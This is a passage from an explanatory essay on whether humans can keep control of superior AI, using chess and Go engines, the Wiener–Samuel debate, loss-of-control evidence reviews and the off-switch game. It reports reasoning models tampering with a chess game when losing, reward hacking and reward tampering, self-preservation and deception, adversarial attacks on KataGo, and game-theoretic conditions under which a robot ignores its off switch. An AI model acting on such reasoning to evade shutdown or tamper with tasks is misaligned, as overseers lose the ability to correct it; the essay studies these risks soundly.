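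The American government has mostly refused to slow AI development. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that "we can't pause" because the Chinese wouldn't. Later that month the developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House, and the government set up a channel with China for reporting AI incidents. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement.

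The government can act quickly to restrict an AI developer. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*). The episode makes it hard to claim that nobody can stop an American developer. It also shows the drawback of relying on officials' discretion, since they can drop a restriction as easily as they impose one. Ramzanali and Lenhart would prefer a new expert agency with powers set out in law. Hassabis has proposed a self-regulatory body like the one that oversees American stockbrokers, which would be quicker to set up but more open to accusations of industry capture. The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam complains that Amodei, who has written at length about aligning AI,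 has not addressed how to align the officials who would have the power to stop it.

China is the harder case. Amodei estimates that the American lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. If American developers waited 90 days after every frontier model and Chinese developers never slowed, that lead would be gone after two to four models. It would probably last longer, because Chinese companies learn partly from American models and lack chips. But a national speed limit can work for only a limited time without either Chinese agreement or tighter control of the chip supply. Nobody has yet tried to negotiate such a limit with China, so the premise that nobody can stop everyone remains untested for AI.

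## What chess can and cannot show about living with superior machines

People already have some experience of living with machines that outperform them. Chess engines have outplayed the best human players for about two decades, and Go programs have done so for about one. Some people find this reassuring because chess is thriving and because, for some years, a person and an engine together could beat an engine alone. Others take it as a warning because nobody can beat a modern engine and because engines kept improving after they reached human level. Each of these arguments depends on a likeness between a board game and the rest of life that may not exist.

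### Chess has flourished

The reassuring argument has three premises.

1. Engines are far better at chess than any person.
2. Chess and its players came to little harm, and in some ways they did better than before.
3. More capable AI will resemble engines in the respects that kept engines harmless.

Being surpassed would then be nothing to fear.

There is good evidence for the second premise. Stafford writes in *Superhuman intelligence already exists* that more people play chess than ever, that many of the new players are young, and that the world championship draws larger audiences in person and online. Exact numbers are hard to find. Chess.com, the largest playing site, announced its 100 millionth member in December 2022, but many accounts belong to people who rarely play. Engines may have had little to do with the growth, since a popular television drama and the lockdowns of 2020 brought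 in many beginners. But engines clearly did not discourage people from playing. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that by December 2025 people had played just over a million online games against versions of Leela that start with a material handicap.

Players also learned from the machines. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analyzes 5.8 million moves that Go professionals made between 1950 and 2021. It uses the Go program KataGo to estimate how much each move changed the player's chance of winning compared with the program's own choice. The quality of play barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol and other strong programs appeared.

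The professionals' improvement does not seem to come only from memorising the programs' moves. About 60% of their moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these improved too. So did moves after the twentieth, when 99% of games had already reached a sequence that nobody had played before. Players also became better at departing from tradition. On Shin and colleagues' quality index, the first new move in a game was on average 0.61 points worse than other moves before the programs arrived, and only about 0.09 points worse afterwards. Because the index relies on KataGo's evaluations, some of the gain may reflect players learning to choose moves that KataGo rates highly, including any it overrates.

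In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to teach grandmasters chess patterns taken directly from AlphaZero's network. They looked for patterns that appeared in its own games but not in human ones, and kept those that another program could learn. Four grandmasters tried puzzles based on these patterns, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried a fresh set. Their scores rose from 0 to 42%, from 33 to 58%, from 25 to 42% and from 38 to 44%. Each set had only 12 or 16 puzzles, so these gains amount to 11 more correct answers out of 52. There was no comparison group, so the second set may have been easier, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. Still, people seem able to learn some of the patterns found in AlphaZero. In *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters*, Bilalic and Vaci (2024) analysed 2.8 million decisions by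 elite chess players, and they also think AI has arguably improved human play instead of replacing it.

This argument depends mainly on its third premise, and several features of chess made engines unusually easy to live with. An engine cannot act outside the board, and the rules fix its goal. It has no authority over anyone, because players can ignore its advice. And hardly anyone except the players had a living at stake.

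Even the players mostly kept their livelihoods, because they sell a contest between people. Stafford argues that people don't value such activities for sheer performance, and he seems to be right, since spectators did not abandon sprinting when cars became faster than runners. The chess precedent is therefore comforting for athletes and musicians, but much less so for translators, because a customer who needs a contract translated usually wants an accurate translation and doesn't much mind who produces it.

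Keeping chess a human contest has also taken some work. Organisers ban engines during play, although TechSpot reports that every serious player now prepares with them. A player with a hidden phone can beat a world champion, so organisers have to look for cheats. *Skill Assessment Versus Prediction in Game Play and Cheating Detection* describes how statisticians help by estimating how unlikely it is that a given person would play so well unaided. Organisers can enforce their ban because they decide who may compete, whereas a bank that banned AI from its own offices could not stop other banks from using it.

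### People and engines in partnership

Another hopeful argument is that people will still be useful even when machines are better than they are. Its evidence is that after chess engines had overtaken people, a person with an engine could still beat an engine alone, so the person must have contributed something the engine lacked. If better machines also continue to lack something people can supply, there will always be a place for people beside them.

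Garry Kasparov helped to start this kind of chess. In 1998, he played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where both could consult a computer. They drew 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. The machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculation. From 2005 to 2008 there were eight large "freestyle" tournaments, in which players could use any computers they liked. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won the first, ahead of grandmasters who also had engines. The amateurs' skill at running the engines and comparing their suggestions mattered more than skill at chess.

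*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares 850 performances from these tournaments with 849 by computers playing alone in the same years, using a later engine, Stockfish 4, to evaluate the moves. Human-engine teams took 85 of the top 100 places for how often their moves matched Stockfish's choice, but their average error was slightly larger than the computers'. So even in the best years for such teams, their advantage depended on the measure. Stockfish's evaluations were also far from perfect, since it rarely ran for more than 20 seconds on a move.

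It is hard to say exactly when people stopped helping chess engines play better. Bridgford puts the change at about 2014, but this chronology is rough and is poor evidence for a particular year. Bridgford's explanation is plausible, since the engine could be searching further while a person thinks, and overruling a modern Stockfish is almost always a mistake.

As a program improves, a reviewer who is no less skilled than before finds it much harder to correct its answers without lowering its score. Suppose the program answers yes-or-no questions, and the reviewer reverses ten of its answers in every hundred. He lowers the score unless at least five of those ten were mistakes. If the program is right 73% of the time, it makes 27 mistakes, and he would find nearly three of them by choosing ten answers at random. If it is right 95% of the time, he has to find all five of its mistakes. If it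 is right 99% of the time, it makes only one mistake, so reversing ten answers lowers the score however skilled he is.

Experiments outside chess find much the same thing. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the usual spread of scores. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23.

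The outcome depended mainly on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. When people were better, the combination outperformed both, by an effect size of 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own, by an effect size of 0.54. In one set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks, the AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People were right about the reviews 55% of the time, and the combination was right 69% of the time. With the birds, people were right 81% of the time and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to trust the machine. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the combinations they studied.

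Most of the systems in that analysis were older than today's chatbots. In October 2026 the same team published a new analysis of only generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, so the average person with AI did better than about 70% of those without. In the 171 results that also tested the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two. AI agents did the searching, reading and calculating for this analysis, and the team checked only 30 papers at each stage. The studies also vary a great deal, and because peer review takes time, many probably tested models that are now out of date.

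The premise that people will always have something to add to machines is therefore false for chess and doubtful for many other decisions. It is more plausible for work that can be divided into parts. In the 2026 analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, but this finding was exploratory and cannot show that dividing the work caused the difference. Few of the earlier experiments had divided tasks this way. Current AI systems are also better at some things than others, so a person may be better at one part of a job long after the machine has become better at the rest. Chess engines had no such gaps that a person could reliably fill, because choosing a move is a single task.

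There can also be legal or safety reasons to keep a person involved even if the results get slightly worse. Somebody may have to answer for a decision, or be able to stop a system that is pursuing the wrong goal. The history of freestyle chess does not bear on these reasons.

### The opponent nobody can beat

The best-known pessimistic use of chess comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *Belief in Intelligence*, he asks what it means to believe that Kasparov is a great player if one can't predict his moves. It means predicting that the game will end in a position that is a win for Kasparov. In the same way, a visitor to a strange city may have no idea which turnings a friend will take to the airport, but can be confident that they will get there. The essay is about what intelligence is. In a talk in 2023, Yudkowsky used the unpredictability of a stronger chess program to explain why he couldn't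 say exactly how a superintelligence would defeat people. The argument then runs:

1. A player who is much better than you will beat you, even though you cannot foresee how.
2. A superintelligence would be much better than people at getting what it pursues.
3. What it pursues might conflict with what people need.

People should then expect to lose such a conflict, and their failure to imagine how it would happen is no comfort.

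This is a good reply to anyone who demands a detailed account of the defeat before taking it seriously. A beginner who cannot see how Stockfish will win still loses. But Yudkowsky says he can predict the end of Kasparov's game because he knows what Kasparov wants on the board. Nobody knows what a future AI will want, so the third premise needs an argument from outside chess. The first premise also assumes that the two sides start from equal positions, as chess players normally do.

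In the experiment *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, a blogger called titotal tested what happens when the two sides start with unequal pieces. titotal is a casual player with an estimated rating of about 1100, which would give less than a one-in-a-million chance of beating the full Stockfish. When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal won about nine games in ten. Stockfish won about half its games without two bishops, about 98% without a rook, and all of them without a knight. Removing the two bishops made up for a gap of more than 2,400 Elo points. A head start can therefore matter more than a very large difference in skill, and titotal infers that a rogue AI might lose if people discovered it early, while they still had overwhelming resources.

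Stockfish, however, is a poor test of how far skill can make up for a head start. It chooses moves by assuming perfect replies. When it is a queen down, every move loses against those replies, so its calculations give little preference to moves that would confuse a beginner. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler explains that in handicap games, finding the best moves matters much less than creating and maintaining tension. The stronger side often has to make its position even worse to get chances.

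Volunteers have since built versions of Leela for this kind of game. At first they only changed a setting to make it play as if its opponent were weaker. *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* records that the networks they then trained for particular handicaps were much stronger. In 2020 the grandmaster David Smerdon played six games against the engine Komodo, which started without a knight. He gave up a win in the first and won the other five. More recently, players from the world's top fifty played about 180 fast games against Leela with the same handicap without winning any. A person now needs to be close to international master strength to score evenly against Leela in fast games when it starts without a queen, whereas titotal easily beat Stockfish at those odds.

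In November 2025 Leela played 31 slow games without a rook against strong players in Jerusalem. Its opponents each had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela moved quickly and played up to a dozen games at once. Everyone who beat it scored at least 97% on a computer's measure of accuracy, and some players who scored above 90% lost. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the team offered $300 to the first titled player who could beat a version that gave up its queen for a knight. Several grandmasters failed before Jeffery Xiong, one of the best fast players in the world, won 20–14. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* describes three matches between Leela and Hikaru Nakamura, who is also among the best.

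| Engine's handicap | Opponent | Result for the human side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Queen (Stockfish) | titotal, rated about 1100 | Won about 90% |
| Two bishops (Stockfish) | titotal | Won about 50% |
| Rook (Stockfish) | titotal | Won about 2% |
| Queen (Leela) | Nakamura, very fast games | Drew the match |
| Queen for knight (Leela) | Xiong, fast games | Won 20–14 |
| Rook (Leela) | Nakamura, fast games | Lost 9.5–4.5 |
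| Rook (Leela) | Players averaging 2166, slow games | 5 wins, 8 draws, 18 losses |
| Knight (Leela) | Nakamura, fast games | Lost 14–2 |

Humans can still beat chess engines with a large enough head start. How large depends on the player, the time available, and how well the engine's developers have prepared it to play at a disadvantage. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that when the engine starts without a rook, strong players perform about 600 rating points better in slow games than in fast ones.

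Another limit of skill is that even the strongest player in the world can lose to a weak one. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo. Each one played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo itself. The resulting opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at settings far beyond human ability. KataGo still lost 72% of the time when it examined ten million possibilities a move.

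One program scored 97% against KataGo with a trick involving a large group of KataGo's stones that forms a ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger to the group until its opponent is about to capture it. Amateurs easily beat the program that uses this trick, even though its score implies a lead of about 600 Elo points over KataGo, which would make it by far the best Go player in the world. Human experts learned the trick and used it without a computer's help to beat several superhuman programs. Training KataGo against the trick did not remove the weakness. Chess engines have blind spots as well. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes positions that Stockfish wrongly evaluates as winning, but points out that it still easily beats every human opponent.

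The Go result is encouraging in one way, because people may be able to find weaknesses in a system that is better than they are. But Wang and colleagues could play against a fixed copy of KataGo as many times as they liked. Developers can test their own models in this way before release. In a real conflict, people might not get many attempts, and the system might change between attempts. Criminals could also look for the same weaknesses, which would endanger anyone who relied on the system.

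### What a head start would be outside games

People would have a head start over an AI system because they already own the power stations, chip factories and weapons. There are more than eight billion of them, and even a very capable system needs computers that somebody else supplies with electricity. People can also inspect a model before they use it, run it on test problems and keep copies of older models to help them. The Jerusalem games suggest that time is another advantage. A rule that makes a system wait for approval is more useful if the person approving has an hour to think rather than a minute.

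titotal admits that chess cannot tell us how much of this would count as a queen. Generals have won battles against much larger armies, and the real world has secrets, betrayals and new inventions, all of which help the cleverer side. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* makes the opposite point, that life is also full of chance. Someone far more intelligent than a meteorologist would still struggle to predict the weather a year ahead. In a single struggle, luck might matter more than a difference in intelligence that would be decisive over many.

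Chess also leaves out two ways people could lose a head start over AI systems. They could notice the conflict too late, and they could already have given away much of their advantage by then. Both chess players can see every piece and know they are playing, but other readers replied to titotal that an AI system that could not yet win would have every reason to wait and behave well. Chess pieces also never change sides, whereas companies give AI systems access to their money, code and customers because that makes the systems more useful.

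### How quickly machines passed human level

The last argument is that machines improve by searching and learning, neither of which stops at human ability, and that they quickly went from beginner to unbeatable in chess, checkers and Go. If general systems do the same, people will have little time to adjust between a system that is worse than they are and one that is far better. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* names Bostrom and Yudkowsky among the writers who think such a leap is possible.

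The claim about search and learning is well supported, since engines are now rated hundreds of points above any person. The claim about speed is mostly wrong. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) estimates that chess programs took about 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman level. From a beginner's rating of 800 to the highest human rating ever, 2882, that is an average gain of about 42 points a year. AI Impacts (2020) also found that Go took more than 30 years. Checkers took about four decades, from Christopher Strachey's program, which was running by 1952, to the University of Alberta's Chinook, which took the world title in 1994. Chinook won only because the champion, Marion Tinsley, withdrew through illness after six draws.

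Chess programs also didn't improve faster as they approached the best players. *Chess and Informatics* dates the first program of master standard, or about 2200, to 1981. Kasparov, whose rating was about 2800, lost to Deep Blue sixteen years later, so programs also gained about 40 points a year over this period. This steady progress could still surprise the people involved if they only noticed the machines when they started losing to them. Kasparov recalls that in 1985, twelve years before that loss, he played 32 chess computers at the same time in Hamburg and beat every one.

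AlphaZero surpassed Stockfish after four hours of training, but those hours involved a great deal of computing. Crowder (2018) notes that it played 44 million games against itself in that time, and its thousands of chips did as much computing as a single chip would do in more than two years. More importantly, researchers had already spent more than sixty years finding a method that worked.

For AI in general, it matters which of these two timescales applies. If a new ability requires a new method, the history of games suggests a wait of years or decades, with plenty of warning. If a developer already has the method and can check the answers automatically, a system could pass through the whole range of human ability in one training run. AI Impacts found that image classifiers took three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one. General systems have already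 begun to pass people at different times in different tasks, so there may be no single event like Deep Blue's victory to mark the change.

How far a machine can surpass people also depends on the task. Tinsley lost fewer than ten serious games of checkers in more than forty years, and in 2007 Chinook's developers proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, so a machine could play only slightly better than he did. Machines could improve on the best chess and Go players by much more than most of those players had supposed. Nobody knows how far machines could surpass people in persuasion, science or military planning, and the answer is probably different for each.

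### Beyond the board

A general agent can act outside the game, which weakens both the comforting and the frightening arguments from chess. A losing chess engine can only look for a better move. But *Sore loser* (Morris, 2025) reports on a study in which some reasoning models that were losing at chess tampered with the game instead of playing it. Chess engines have been safe partly because they had no way to do this, so their good record is little evidence about systems that can.

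But people also have options that a chess player lacks. A player who is losing to Stockfish has to find good moves or resign, because changing the rules would spoil the point of playing. People who are losing control of an AI agent can cut off its access, ask for help, use another system against it, or switch off the computers it runs on. They can also decide beforehand not to put it in charge of anything. Stopping an agent can disrupt work that depends on it, whereas closing a chess program does not. If an agent pays a company's suppliers and the staff who used to do it have left, a company that switches the agent off has to find another way to pay the suppliers quickly.

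## Whether a gap in capability means a loss of control

An off switch helps only if people realise in time that they need to use it. Norbert Wiener stressed this point in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* in May 1960. Arthur Samuel, who pioneered the learning checkers programs that Wiener used as an example, replied there that September. They disagreed about whether people still control a machine they have built if it is better than they are at some task.

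### Wiener and Samuel

Wiener thought that learning programs had already escaped their programmer's "completely effective control". He wrote that they could beat the programmer at checkers after 10 to 20 hours of practice, using tactics the programmer might not have foreseen. He used this example to reject a popular version of Lovelace's objection, which holds that a machine must always remain subject to its makers because it can produce only what they put into it.

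He accepted that people may eventually understand any machine they build, but they may do so too late, just as a car can hit a wall before the driver reacts. He compared the overseers of a fast machine to patients with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because they can't sense their body's position. People can likewise have a working switch and not know when to use it. This can happen even when the machine isn't clever. A bottle factory that maximises output can bankrupt its owner before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier.

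Wiener also thought that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He supposed that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated less intelligent Roman masters. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) describes four kinds of control that help to explain why intelligence and subservience conflict. Suppose a manager tells an AI agent to pay every invoice that arrives this week, and one of them is a forgery. Under explicit control, the agent follows the order literally and pays the forgery. Under implicit control, it uses common sense and leaves the forgery out. Under intention-based control, it works out what the manager wants and might also query a genuine invoice with a suspicious total. Under delegated control, it does whatever it thinks the manager would approve of, without waiting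 for orders.

Each step can make the agent more useful but harder to predict. Wiener was right that there is a trade-off, but it doesn't have to apply equally to every order. An agent could interpret most orders freely and still obey the order to stop.

Samuel replied that a machine is not a genie and "does not possess a will" (Today in Science History, *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. He wrote that anyone who believes otherwise must believe in magic or think human will is an illusion. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* shows that newspapers reported this as reassurance from an IBM expert. IBM sold computers, so Samuel had a reason to be reassuring, but he still held this view later. In comments he wrote at Stanford about Wiener's work, Samuel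 (1981) called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" and complained that people who shared them blamed the computer for man's failings.

Wiener and Samuel disagreed less about machines having a will than Samuel's reply suggests. In a February 1964 interview with U.S. News & World Report, *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, Wiener said that machines would not declare war unless people created a setup in which they would. If people let machines become smarter than them, he said, the result would be suicide, not assassination.

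Wiener also made the checkers case sound more alarming than it was. Samuel could not foresee his program's moves, but he kept control of it because he could stop it, change its scoring or erase it. The program was also not a very strong player. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* explains that people exaggerated its single win against Robert Nealey in 1962, which left a false impression that checkers was solved. In the 1964 interview, Wiener said that the machine had beaten its inventor only until the inventor learned a little more about checkers.

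### What training has changed

Samuel was right that we can explain what a machine does without magic or a mysterious will. Developers choose the text that a language model learns from, the rewards that shape it and the tests it has to pass. Everything it does follows from these choices and from the input it gets from users and other sources.

His argument fails where he says the machine follows the programmer's rules. The developers of a neural network write the rule for changing its settings, but training produces the settings themselves. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output. They add that the training objective often captures only part of what the developers want. A trained system can therefore do harm that results from its makers' choices but that none of them wanted, just as a printer can cause a misprint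 without intending it.

Burck reported in 1964 that Samuel acknowledged one possible exception, which was that people might one day build a machine as complex as the brain that would act independently of them. Samuel thought this about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night, because nobody knew enough about the brain's connections to copy them. He also expected that people would have to understand thought better to build better mechanical brains, and that this understanding would give them more control. Developers have since trained enormous networks without understanding how the finished connections work. This removes Samuel's main reason for confidence, though it doesn't show that such systems will act independently.

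Wiener's warning about purposes has held up better. He thought that people would train machines to fight a nuclear war by having them play war games, since there could be no real experience to learn from. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points even if the country did not survive. He concluded that people who cannot interrupt a machine had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they want.

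### The argument today

Other writers had worried about control before 1960. *TASRA* (2023), a classification of the risks that AI poses to society, traces the concern back to fiction by Samuel Butler. In a letter to a New Zealand newspaper in 1863, Butler predicted that people would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and called for the destruction of every machine. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), a nation destroys its more recent machines for fear of what they might become. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) points out that machines never take control in the novel, although Turing cited it when he wrote that machines might.

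*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) quotes a 1951 radio talk in which Turing considered keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". He thought that even then people should feel greatly humbled as a species. In the mid-1960s the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better ones. He called it the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The condition is strange because people would depend on the machine's cooperation to learn how to control it.

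The modern argument combines these concerns.

1. People are building systems more capable than themselves.
2. These systems act on goals.
3. Their goals may differ from people's.
4. In a conflict, the more capable side tends to prevail.
5. People will therefore lose control.

The premises do not support such a definite conclusion. If the goals only *may* differ and the more capable side only *tends* to win, then people may lose control, and the probability could be large or small. Someone who gave each of the four premises an independent 80% chance of being true would give all four together only a 41% chance. The premises are probably not independent, though. For example, a more capable system may also be better at hiding goals that its makers would reject.

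### The abilities that matter

A system could be far better than people at mathematics and still be unable to escape their control. To escape, it would need particular abilities, such as hiding its plans, copying itself to other computers or persuading people to help it. It would also have to overcome companies and governments that have AI systems of their own, which would be much harder than outwitting one employee.

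Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control. Three of them independently judged whether each study measured what it claimed to measure, covered the whole of the property, and applied outside the laboratory. They rated the evidence as "weakly plausible" for six properties:

- strategic deception
- reward hacking, which means scoring well in unintended ways
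- persuasion
- self-preservation
- agency
- goal misgeneralisation, in which a system carries the wrong goal into new situations

They found the evidence on autonomous replication too contradictory to support a judgement, because the two studies disagreed on whether it suggested the ability. They rated situational awareness, a system's knowledge of what it is and where it is running, "weakly implausible". The best study found evidence against it, and two studies with more positive results could not rule out that the models had memorised their answers.

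These labels describe the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of a disaster. The researchers chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking results, yet the evidence was still weak. But the review covers only systems available up to mid-2025, and Uuk and colleagues note that several of the properties are becoming more pronounced. Better evidence may also be hard to get, because no responsible researcher would let a system try to spread across the real internet.

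### Goals without a drive to dominate

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American, that people confuse intelligence with the urge to dominate. Intelligence is the ability to use knowledge to pursue a goal, but it does not supply the goal. Humans want to survive and gain status because these wants were useful to their ancestors, and machines have no such ancestry. LeCun and Zador write that even among animals, intelligence does not always come with dominance. Orangutans are clever and live mostly alone, and female Asian elephants cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy.

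This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a sufficiently clever machine must become ambitious, but the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had already argued in 2008 that a machine could try to preserve itself without any instinct to survive. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues quote Stuart Russell's version, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee still has a reason to stop people switching it off. Money, computing power and freedom from interference also help with almost any goal, so systems with very different goals might all seek them. Researchers call these instrumental goals, because a system pursues them as means to something else.

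An instrumental reason to resist interruption can be weak, however. It affects only a system that can foresee the interruption and act to prevent it, which is why a chess engine never resists being closed. If another robot will fetch the coffee anyway, the first has little reason to stay on. A model that stops after answering one question has much less to gain from staying on than an agent does partway through a month-long project. Developers are now building agents for long projects, so the reason to resist interruption could get stronger even if nobody gives a machine a survival instinct.

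### Goals that differ from the makers' goals

LeCun and Zador also write that intelligence can serve "whatever goals we set for it". They mention Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to harm people, although many of Asimov's stories are about the laws failing. Their view has some commercial logic. Customers want systems that do as they ask, developers can retrain a model that misbehaves, and Anthropic could hardly have sold so much to businesses if its models usually ignored instructions.

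But success on ordinary tasks does not show which goal a system has learned. Suppose a developer rewards a model whenever its program passes a set of tests. A model that tries to write good software and a model that tries to pass the tests will earn nearly the same rewards, until one of them finds a way to pass without writing good software. Uuk and colleagues found two consistent studies of such behaviour. In some cases, models went from simply gaming a task to tampering with the reward itself, and the usual remedies did not entirely stop it. This was rare, though, and neither study showed that it arises under natural conditions.

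A difference in goals also doesn't have to lead to a conflict over control. A model that writes longer answers than its users want is slightly misaligned, but nobody has to fight it for control. Uuk and colleagues add that people could control a misaligned system with enough safeguards. They think a perfectly aligned system would remain controllable. OpenAI, however, has warned that people might be unable to control even an aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding.

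### How the less able direct the more able

In everyday life, people often direct others who know much more than they do, which seems to conflict with the claim that the more capable side prevails.

| Who directs whom | What keeps the arrangement in place | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An owner and an engineer | Pay, contracts, and other engineers who can check the work | Fraud that the owner cannot recognise |
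| A patient and a surgeon | Professional ethics, licensing and the threat of a lawsuit | An operation the patient did not need |
| An elected government and its generals | Law, divided commands and the officers' loyalty | A coup |
| An infant and its parents | The parents' love, with relatives and courts behind it | Neglect |

These cases show that greater ability does not automatically bring control. The engineer may think the owner is a fool and still do what he says, because she wants her salary and cannot easily take over the company. The owner doesn't need engineering skill if he can hire a second engineer to inspect the first one's work.

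The infant has no such means of control. It cannot understand its parents, dismiss them or correct their mistakes. Its crying works because they care about it, so this is a case of alignment without control. Geoffrey Hinton suggested in 2025 that developers should try to give AI systems something like a mother's instincts, because a mother and her baby were the only case he could think of in which a less intelligent being directs a more intelligent one. Even if this worked, people would be relying on the system to care about them.

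Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a person and a robot with a company and its employee. Economists explain how pay can give an employee reasons to serve the company, although no contract can cover every situation. Unlike an employee, a robot starts with no private interests. Its goals go wrong when its designers cannot write down the right behaviour for every case, much as a contract leaves gaps.

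Several of the owner's protections do not apply to AI. A model does not need a salary or fear prison, and a company can run thousands of copies of it at once. But developers can inspect and test a model in ways no employer could test an engineer. They can also have one model check another, as the owner does with his second engineer, though this fails if both models have the same flaw or cooperate. Comparisons with a chess player who cannot beat an engine are relevant only if these arrangements fail and people and machines are in a contest.

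### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked when a machine has a reason to let people switch it off. In their model, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or tell a person its plan and wait. The person then either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it is uncertain what that is. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) treats this uncertainty as a move by Nature, which sets the value of the action before the robot chooses.

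Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If the robot acts at once, it can expect

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.

Switching itself off is worth 0 to the robot. If it defers to a person who always judges correctly, only the good action goes ahead, so the average is 0.6 × 10, or 6. The robot does better by waiting because it learns something from the person's decision.

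Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability *q*, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × (1 − *q*) × 10 − 0.4 × *q* × 10 = 6 − 10*q*.

If the person errs a tenth of the time, deferring is worth 5, still much better than the 2 from acting at once. At *q* = 0.4, deferring is also worth 2, so the robot no longer has a reason to defer. If the person errs more often than that, the robot serves them better by ignoring the switch.

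The robot's confidence matters just as much. If it thinks the action is good with probability *p*, and *p* is at least one half, then by the same calculation it should defer only while *q* is less than 1 − *p*, which means the person must be wrong less often than the robot would be if it always went ahead. The next table assumes a person who errs 5% of the time.

| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring |
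| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 2 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 8 | 8.5 |
| 95% | 9 | 9 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.4 |

The person's judgement is equally good in every row, but the robot's reason to defer disappears as its own judgement improves. A gap in capability can therefore weaken control even when a machine's only goal is the person's good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool. Nobody would want the car to give the toddler an off switch. The same reasoning would apply to us if AI systems became far better than we are at judging what is good for us.

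Their general result allows the action to have any value. Let the robot's estimate of that value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and let π be the probability that the person allows the action, which depends on its true value. The advantage of deferring over the robot's next best choice is

σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(*C*).

E[π′] is the average rate at which π rises with the value of the action, and *C* is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The robot therefore has more reason to defer when it is less certain and when the person's decisions follow the true value more closely. If the person presses the switch at random, E[π′] is zero and the robot gains nothing by waiting.

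The example assumes that a bad action does as much harm as a good one does good, but some mistakes are far worse than a missed opportunity. In the last row of the table, the robot is 99% sure and the person errs 5% of the time. If the harm from a bad action were more than about 52 instead of 10, deferring would be better again. The person would sometimes stop a good action, losing a gain of 10, but would prevent most of the rare disasters. A well-designed machine should therefore still defer to less able people before doing anything drastic or irreversible.

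This assumes that the robot's goal is the person's good and that it knows how uncertain it ought to be. A robot that is wrongly 99% sure will use the same reasoning to ignore a person who is right. If it is certain of a fixed objective, as in most traditional designs, it has a reason to avoid being switched off unless the person never makes mistakes. Designers cannot solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible, because it would then be useless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that uncertainty reduces a robot's usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from, so oversight may be hardest to preserve in the most versatile systems. They also warn that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

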